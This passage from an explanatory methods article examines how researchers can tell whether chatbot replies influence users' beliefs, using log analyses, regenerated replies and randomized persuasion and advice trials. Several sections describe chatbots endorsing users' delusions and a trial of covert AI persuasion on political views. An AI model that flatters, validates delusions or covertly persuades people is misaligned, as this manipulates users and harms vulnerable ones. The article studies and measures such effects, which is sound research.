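Pooling all the users gives a false result. Overall, 74 percent of users endorse the idea after an endorsing reply, compared with 26 percent after any other reply, but the difference within each row is zero. The analyst doesn't have to know why the users in the top row are more convinced, because chance alone determined which reply each of them got.

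Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) formalize this idea in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They describe each exchange as a "micro experiment" on one person and prove that such data can identify causal effects even when hidden causes affect both users' preferences and the replies they might receive. Their method gives each outcome a weight based on 1 divided by the probability of the kind of reply the user saw, so outcomes that follow unlikely replies count for more.

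Some models report the probabilities of their tokens. For others, the analyst can run the same model on the logged context repeatedly and count how often each kind of reply appears. Athey and colleagues suggest continuing until the kind the user saw has appeared a set number of times. If endorsing replies have a 25 percent chance and the target is five, this takes 20 runs on average. Dividing 20 by 5 gives 4, which is the correct weight, 1 ÷ 0.25. Using a fixed number of runs instead would overstate the weights on average.

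### What a single score throws away

A Granger regression holds a few scores fixed, not the whole context, and two messages with the same score can be very different. "I'm fine, I suppose" and "I'm fine, thanks!" might both score 6, but the AI reads the words and may answer the first more gently.

Among replies to messages with the same scores, the AI's tone therefore varies for two reasons. Some of the variation comes from random sampling, and the rest comes from wording that the scores missed. Suppose these have variances of 0.05 and 0.25. The wording also reflects the user's hidden mood, so each point of AI tone that comes from it goes with a user's next message that is 0.6 points higher, whatever the AI writes. The weight in the Granger regression is then:

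True effect + 0.6 × 0.25 ÷ (0.05 + 0.25) = true effect + 0.5

An AI with no influence would get a weight of 0.5. To remove this error, the analyst can take the tone of the actual reply and subtract the average tone of the replies the model would give to the full context. This leaves only the random part of the tone, and its weight equals the true effect.

The same calculation corrects the result when the AI says first what the user was already going to say. The hint the AI guesses from is part of the context, so the average reply already contains the guess, and random departures from that average carry no information about where the user was heading. The calculation would also detect the effect of an AI that offsets the user's moods if its replies varied a little by chance. But the method can't create variation, so it can't test an AI whose replies are constant, and it still needs a very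 long log to test one that mirrors the user almost perfectly.

### Where the sampling argument fails

#### Replies that hardly vary

A chatbot may word its replies differently each time and still agree with the user every time. If the random variation in the AI's score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the unpredictable part of the user's next score has a standard deviation of 0.8, an analyst needs 6,400 turn pairs to estimate the AI's influence with a standard error of 0.05. If the standard deviation of the AI's random variation is only 0.05, the analyst needs about 102,000.

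Athey and colleagues recommend excluding contexts where one kind of reply is nearly certain, because the few exceptions would otherwise get enormous weights. The result then applies only to contexts where either kind of reply was reasonably likely, which may be the least worrying ones in delusional conversations.

#### Context that nobody logged

Anything missing from the log is a problem if it affected the reply and also contains information about the user. For example, the log may omit a stored memory from last month's chat that the user is getting divorced, or the sound of the user crying in a voice conversation. A system prompt that is the same for everyone is less of a problem for the comparison, but the analyst still needs it to calculate the probabilities.

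The analyst also needs the right model version and settings. Athey and colleagues note that companies have kept most, but not all, of their older models available. For some of the people Mehta and colleagues studied, even the name of the model is unknown.

A calibration check can expose some of these gaps. Among contexts where 30 percent of the new runs endorse the user's idea, about 30 percent of the original replies should have endorsed it. If 50 percent did, the analyst is probably using a different model or an incomplete context. Athey and colleagues also propose a placebo test using a reply that cannot have affected the user because the user never saw it.

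#### Users who regenerate or quit

Suppose a model endorses a theory in a random half of its replies, whatever the user believes. Skeptics accept the first reply, but believers ask for a new one once if the first doesn't endorse the theory. If the log keeps only the last version, 75 percent of the logged replies to believers endorse the theory, compared with 50 percent for skeptics. The user's belief has affected which reply appears in the log, so the logged reply is no longer random. Keeping every version would solve this, because the first reply is still random.

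Quitting has a similar effect on the user's side. Suppose 100 users get a challenge and 100 get agreement. In each group, half are firm believers who score 8 and half are waverers who score 4. Nobody changes their mind, but 25 of the believers who got a challenge leave in annoyance. The average next score is 5.3 after a challenge and 6 after agreement, so challenges seem to reduce belief. A follow-up survey that also reached the people who left would find no difference between the groups.

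#### Effects that build up

Comparing different replies to the same context measures how one more reply affects a user, given everything that came before. If 200 agreeable replies have already persuaded the user, their effect is part of the context, so the comparison does not measure it.

Small effects per turn are hard to interpret because their total depends on whether they fade. If each agreeable reply raises a user's belief by 0.05 points and nothing fades, 200 replies add 10 points. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each turn, the total never exceeds 0.5 points. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to follow users for many turns after each reply, and later replies and outside events add noise during that time.

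### Sequences of replies

The effect of a whole sequence of AI replies is hard to estimate because a user's message in the middle of a conversation is partly a result of earlier replies and also affects what the AI writes next. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding.

Suppose an AI sends two replies, each of which agrees with the user or challenges them. Chance decides the first. After agreement, 60 percent of users write a convinced message, compared with 30 percent after a challenge. The AI then mirrors them, agreeing with 90 percent of convinced users and 10 percent of the others. The user's final belief score is 2, plus 4 if their middle message was convinced, plus 1 if the second reply agreed. An analyst wants to compare two agreements with two challenges:

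| Method | Estimated difference in final belief |
|---|---|
| Hold the middle message fixed | 1.0 |
| Ignore the middle message | 4.5 |
| Use the g-formula | 2.2 |

Controlling for the user's message between the chatbot's two replies removes the effect of the first reply, which works entirely through that message. Leaving the message out of the analysis makes the effect of agreement look too large, because users who got two agreeing replies were mostly convinced before the second one.

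The g-formula gives the correct answer. It takes the expected final score for each kind of middle message and averages these scores using the probabilities that follow from the first reply:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | a₁, m, a₂] × P(m | a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the replies the analyst chooses, m is the user's middle message, Y is the final score and E is an average. The result is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 if both replies agree with the user, and 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 if both challenge the user.

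Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, use the g-formula to study how people's edits affect the quality of the final text when they write with an AI. The treatment therefore comes from the human, not the AI. They argue that the earlier text usually contains everything that affects both the edits and the quality. That seems doubtful, since a writer's skill may improve both in ways the record doesn't show. The assumption is more plausible for the effect of an AI's replies on a user, because the AI's replies are based only on its context.

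Any particular text is extremely unlikely to occur, so Zhang and colleagues also estimate the effect of shifting every text slightly in some direction, such as toward formality. They define this effect as the change in the average outcome divided by the size of the shift, for a very small shift. The equivalent for a chatbot would be making every reply slightly more agreeable. A researcher can estimate the effect of this from existing replies only if they vary in agreeableness.

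In practice, the g-formula also requires a model of how users respond, and errors in that model can accumulate over a long conversation. Summarizing the history makes the modeling easier. Fresh and Shin suggest sorting histories into groups such as low, medium and high civility, but they warn that differences within each group can still confound the result. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes learning a summary from a language model's internal representation, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cautions that estimates may be sensitive to the choice of representation.

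### Which part of a reply mattered

Random sampling can show that one reply affected users differently from another, but not why. A warm reply may also be longer and contain more questions and more agreement. Athey and colleagues therefore define the effect of a feature as the combined effect of that feature and whatever else the model tends to write in replies that have it. A developer who wants to select warmer replies from the same model needs this estimate, but a psychologist who wants to know whether warmth itself changes beliefs needs the effect of warmth alone.

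In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) try to isolate the effect of a military background on ratings from an experiment in which 1,886 voters scored biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100. Biographies with a military background also differed in education, family details and length. They had Llama 3 reproduce the biographies, recorded its internal representation of each one, and trained a neural network to extract the other features that affected the ratings. After adjusting for these features, they found that a military background had a significant effect.

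Their method requires separability, meaning that a writer could change the feature of interest without changing the others. This assumption is reasonable for military service, but it may fail for a reply that endorses a delusion, because endorsing someone's belief is also a way of validating them. The method also requires access to a model's internal representation, which companies do not provide for most commercial chatbots, although an open model can reproduce those chatbots' replies.

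A representation can be too detailed. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains that it can contain the treatment itself. If the representation shows with certainty whether a reply endorses the delusion, no endorsing reply has the same representation as a non-endorsing one, so the analyst has no matching replies to compare.

The same wording can also have different effects in different contexts. Fresh and Shin give the example of an AI that writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions." This sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after several dismissive replies. The average effect across both contexts could be close to zero even if the sentence strongly affected users in each.

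### Patterns and explanations

| Pattern in the log | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The AI's scores predict the user's, but not the reverse | The AI influenced the user; the AI said first what the user was about to say |
| Each speaker's scores predict the other's | They influenced each other; the AI only responded, and its replies reflected a mood or belief that the user's scores missed; the conversations differed from the start |
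| The user's scores predict the AI's, but not the reverse | The AI had no influence; it mirrored the user too closely to test; the log was too short |
| The AI's score never changes | The AI persuaded the user steadily; the AI had no influence |
| The user's mood stays level while the AI's tone responds to it | The user's mood was stable anyway; the AI offset each change |
| Both speakers' scores rise together | One influenced the other; they amplified each other; an outside event affected the user and the AI followed |
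| Random differences between replies to the same context predict the user's next message | Some feature of the reply influenced the user; the log omits part of the context; users regenerated replies or quit |
| Random differences between replies do not predict the user's next message | Single replies had little effect; the replies varied too little; the influence built up over many turns |

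## Experiments that vary the chatbot's replies

A log contains only the variation in replies that the chatbot happened to produce. A researcher who runs the chatbot can create more variation by randomly assigning people to versions that behave differently. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in beliefs, moods and personality, including traits that nobody measured. If the groups' beliefs then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions caused it. The researcher doesn't have to choose a lag or assume that there are no hidden causes. Random errors in the belief scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

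A trial of this kind estimates the average effect of using one version of the chatbot rather than another. Fresh and Shin call this the effect of a policy, the rule a chatbot uses to turn the conversation so far into its next message. The trial does not estimate the effect of any particular message or feature. They point out that an instruction to be civil might also make the chatbot seem more expert and lead to longer conversations. A trial could then find an effect of the instruction even if civility itself had none.

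### Trials of persuasion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experiments on AI persuasion generally ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they read text written by an AI or talk with one. In the largest such experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People who talked with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 percentage points closer to the AI's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

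Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, went on to measure behavior by having AI models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55,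 so a moderate correlation is still possible.

In all these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a topic that the AI had instructions to argue about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested persuasion in more ordinary use. After four weeks on a custom-built chatbot, 3,160 American voters either kept the normal version or got one that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks with the version that argued moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that some of the other participants had at the end.

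The covert chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered the topic. This doesn't fully explain the small effect, which the researchers estimated at only 0.068 even among people who heard the argument because of their assignment. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

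### Trials of advice and well-being

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the problem group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also given suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5 percent of that group said they had followed them. The problem group felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

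The researchers also varied whether the chatbot knew personal details about the user, which raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Users were also more likely to follow advice in conversations that contained more pieces of it, but Luettgau and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of the amount of advice, which they did not vary. A user who is eager to change may both prompt the chatbot to give more advice and be more willing to act on it.

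*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Both the AI and the users behaved differently across these conditions, but the researchers detected no significant effect of condition on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. A directional test on the messages from such a trial could therefore find a lot of influence even if none of it affected those outcomes.

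A March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for daily minutes of use. That adjustment is risky because the condition affected the minutes, which averaged 4.35 a day for text and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Text users who chatted for six minutes a day may be different kinds of people from engaging-voice users who did the same, so comparing them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

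In both versions, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Nobody assigned them to use it more, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether all the conditions affected people equally.

### Mechanisms, rare harms and long use

Surveys before and after a conversation measure the total change in belief but not when it happened. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial position. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partway back.

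A Granger regression would describe the second group badly, because it gives the AI's last message the same weight at every turn. With belief ratings, researchers also don't have to guess what a person believes from the tone of a short reply. However, answering the same question after every message may make people more aware that the AI is trying to persuade them.

Rare harms are much harder to study by experiment. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people would develop a delusion over some period with an ordinary chatbot, and 2 in 10,000 would with a more agreeable one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this doubling, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. The total is six times the number of people in the largest persuasion experiments, which lasted only minutes.

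Participants in the four-week trial averaged about five minutes a day with the chatbot, whereas the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied averaged more than 20,000 messages per person. Luettgau and colleagues say they studied a single conversation, rather than intensive or crisis use, partly for ethical and safety reasons. Researchers still need logs to study the heaviest users, so they need to know how far they can trust tests on logs.

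### Checking the tests against a known effect

If a trial's researchers kept the transcripts, an analyst could run a directional test on them without looking at the survey answers, then compare the result with the effect that the trial measured. No published study appears to have done this. Goodall and colleagues came closest when they measured the flow between persuaders and persuadees in appeals for charity. But every persuadee in those conversations heard an appeal, so the persuaders' true effect is unknown.

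The experiments with 76,977 people would suit such a check, because the researchers know how persuasive each model was:

| Model in the third study | Effect on agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 |

A valid test should show that users moved toward the AI's side. F statistics and transfer entropy don't show the direction of an effect, so the analyst would also need the regression weights or a separate measure of direction. The test should also rank the models correctly. With only four models, a random ranking would be correct once in 24 tries, so the analyst should include the different instructions in the ranking too.

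Checking the size of the estimated influence requires calculating the gap it predicts between the trial's two groups of users. Suppose a regression on the transcripts gives the user's own last score a weight of 0.8 and the AI's last score a weight of 0.1, and the persuasive AI's messages score 5 points higher than a neutral AI's. Each turn then adds 0.5 points to the gap between the groups, while 80 percent of the existing gap carries over. After seven turns, users of the persuasive AI should score about 2 points higher. If the trial found a gap of half a point on the same scale, the regression would have overestimated the AI's influence by a factor of four.

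The tests might well fail, because an AI told to argue for one side does so in every message, so its score hardly changes within a conversation. Comparing persuasive with neutral conversations would provide variation, but giving each conversation its own constant would remove it.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned people to see a warning or no warning before an AI tried to persuade them. The AI had the same task in both groups, but the warning made people harder to persuade. A Granger-style test should therefore give a lower value for the warned group if it measures influence, but it might give the same value for both groups if it mainly measures how well the AI anticipates its user.

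The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the effect on attitudes or the effect on petition signatures as the true one. If the two really are unrelated, a test can't rank chatbots correctly on both. A test of stance in the messages is more likely to match the attitude results, but matching them would not justify using the test to predict what people will do.

### Randomizing one reply at a time

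Researchers can also randomize within a conversation. At a chosen point, the software generates two replies, such as one that agrees with the user and one that raises a doubt, and sends one at random. Because the choice doesn't depend on the user's history, the average difference between users' next messages measures the effect of one kind of reply compared with the other. Fresh and Shin liken the design to medical trials that randomize patients again at each stage of treatment.

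Choosing between replies at random works on the same principle as using the model's own random sampling, but needs far less data. In the earlier example, the AI's score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an analyst needed 6,400 turn pairs to estimate its influence with a standard error of 0.05. If a coin chooses between replies that score 2 points apart, the standard deviation is 1, and the analyst needs 256 turn pairs for the same standard error.

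The estimate applies only to the points in a conversation where the researcher intervened. For example, a reply expressing doubt may help at turn 3 but annoy a user who has spent a month on a theory. The two replies may differ in length or warmth as well as in agreement with the user. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing from a fixed set of prepared messages, but Fresh and Shin warn that the exchange may then not be much like a conversation.

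### Simulated users

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation. A researcher can set how easily the chatbot changes its stated opinions, run thousands of conversations and see whether a directional test recovers the setting. One setting should be zero, to check for false positives.

The simulated user in the belief-tracing study keeps its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate arguments. The program then raises or lowers the beliefs each argument concerns, by an amount that depends on whether this simulated user responds to logic, emotion or authority. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

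Many researchers simply tell a language model to act as the user. Moore and colleagues found that such simulated users responded too readily to a naive persuader, and that changing the simulator also changed which AI models seemed most persuasive. GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations were, giving real people an average of 80, the Bayesian simulated user 81 and the plain language model 65. Because these ratings came from a language model, they are only modest evidence that the Bayesian simulated user's views change as people's do. A directional test that fails on simulated users is unlikely to work on real ones, but a test that passes may still fail on real users.

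Simulated users also let researchers replay a dangerous conversation without risk to anyone. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) did this with simulated mental-health chats. The researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, then generated new replies to the same user message and to a calmer version of it. The chatbot's behavior depended on which message it received. In a separate test, replacing the concerning reply with a safer one also made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. These tests scored the chatbot's behavior, so they don't establish that a real user would have calmed down.

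### Replies the user never saw

The last design needs only a log and access to the model that produced it. For each turn pair, the analyst has the model write a second reply from the same conversation history. The user never saw this regenerated reply, so it cannot have influenced their next message. The model had the same information both times, so if the two replies predict that message equally well, the prediction should reflect anticipation. Any extra predictive power in the reply the user saw is evidence of influence.

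No published study appears to have used this comparison, so the only support for it is the argument about random sampling. The comparison requires the same conditions, including the complete context, the original model version and a log in which users did not choose among several replies.

The earlier example of an AI that notices wording the scores miss shows what to expect. Among replies to messages with the same scores, the AI's tone had a variance of 0.25 from the user's wording and 0.05 from random sampling. An analyst who predicts the user's next score from each reply separately would get these weights:

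| True effect of the AI's tone | Weight on the seen reply | Weight on the regenerated reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

A regenerated reply can therefore predict the user's next message well even when the AI has real influence, because it resembles the reply the user saw. The difference between the weights is also much smaller than the true effect, since only a sixth of the variance in tone is random. To recover the effect, the analyst multiplies by the total variance and divides by the random part:

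True effect = 0.05 × 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 0.30

The analyst can estimate the random part as half the variance of the difference between the two replies' scores. If the replies hardly vary, equal weights are not evidence that the AI had no influence.

Detecting small differences requires long logs. If the unpredictable part of the user's next score has a standard deviation of 0.8, estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 10,200 turn pairs with one regenerated reply each. With ten regenerated replies each, it takes about 5,600, because their average better estimates what the model would normally have written.

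#### Ways to get a false excess

The analyst should compare scores for the user's beliefs or mood rather than the exact words of the user's messages. If the chatbot asks about the user's sister, the next message will probably mention her, so a reply containing that question will predict the message better than a reply without it. The question influenced the topic, but the user's beliefs may not have changed.

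Whoever scores the user's messages must not see the AI's replies. Otherwise the reply the user saw could affect the score of the user's message, while the regenerated reply could not, and this labeling error would look like influence on the user.

A fair comparison would use every turn, or turns chosen without looking at the replies. *DelusionEval* already has new replies to real conversation histories, but it chose those histories because the original chatbot behaved badly in them.

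Some of the persuasion experiments also generated replies that users never saw. In certain conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI draft 12 or 20 replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. That choice was not random either, so the drafts that users saw differed systematically from the rest. Sending a randomly chosen draft would have made the comparison fair. In *ChatbotID*, users had been answering another human and saw none of the AI's replies, so seen and unseen replies could not be compared.

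### Ethics and privacy

The trials protected their participants in ways that also limit the results. Luettgau and colleagues told people that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. A second program screened every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, about 1 percent of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message, so the trial can't show how such messages affect people.

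Covert persuasion is harder to justify, because people can't agree to a particular attempt without learning about it. Participants in the basic-income trial agreed to join a study in which they knew they might encounter persuasive information, and knowing this may have made them more alert than ordinary users. They rated the covert version as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it.

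An experiment can also test a change meant to make a chatbot safer. Researchers could compare a company's normal replies with replies that add a reason for doubt, so that nobody gets a more agreeable chatbot than the company already provides. They would still need to watch for harm, since contradicting a delusion can backfire, and stop the trial early if one version proved clearly worse.

Regenerating replies doesn't show anyone a new message, but the model has to process private conversations again. Outsiders could not do this with only the yes/no labels that Mehta and colleagues plan to release, because the model needs the full text. A company could instead run the comparison on its own servers and publish only the scores for the reply the user saw, the regenerated reply and the user's next message. Outside researchers could then check the calculation without reading the conversations,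 though they would have to trust the scoring.

### Monitoring many users and judging one

Regulators and companies may want to know whether a new model influences its users more than the old one did. They can find out by averaging over many conversations. In the example with a true effect of 0.30, a single conversation of 20 turn pairs, with one regenerated reply for each, gives an estimate with a margin of error of about ±2.2, which is too wide to distinguish strong influence from none or from influence in the opposite direction. Averaging over 10,000 such conversations reduces the margin to about ±0.02.

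Testing every conversation separately at a threshold of 0.05 would also flag about 500 of the 10,000 even if the AI influenced nobody.

Even precise data on one person would not show whether the chatbot had harmed them. In the advice trial, roughly 6 to 8 percent of participants had clinically meaningful increases in symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. The fact that someone got worse after receiving advice therefore does not show that the advice was the cause. Suppose another trial found that 9 percent of people got worse with one chatbot and 7 percent with another. The first chatbot would be responsible for 2 extra cases in every 100 users, but the trial would not identify which 2 of the 9 they were.

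Independent auditors could monitor a chatbot by sending it the same prompts over time and looking for replies that become more political, as proposed in the basic-income trial paper. The researchers did something similar when they replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would find an opening. The third of users with the most predicted openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the chatbot was no more successful at persuading them. An audit of replies can therefore detect an attempt at persuasion, but measuring its effect requires data on the users. If an audit or a regenerated-reply comparison raised concern about a new model, the company could compare it with the old one in a randomized trial before releasing it widely.
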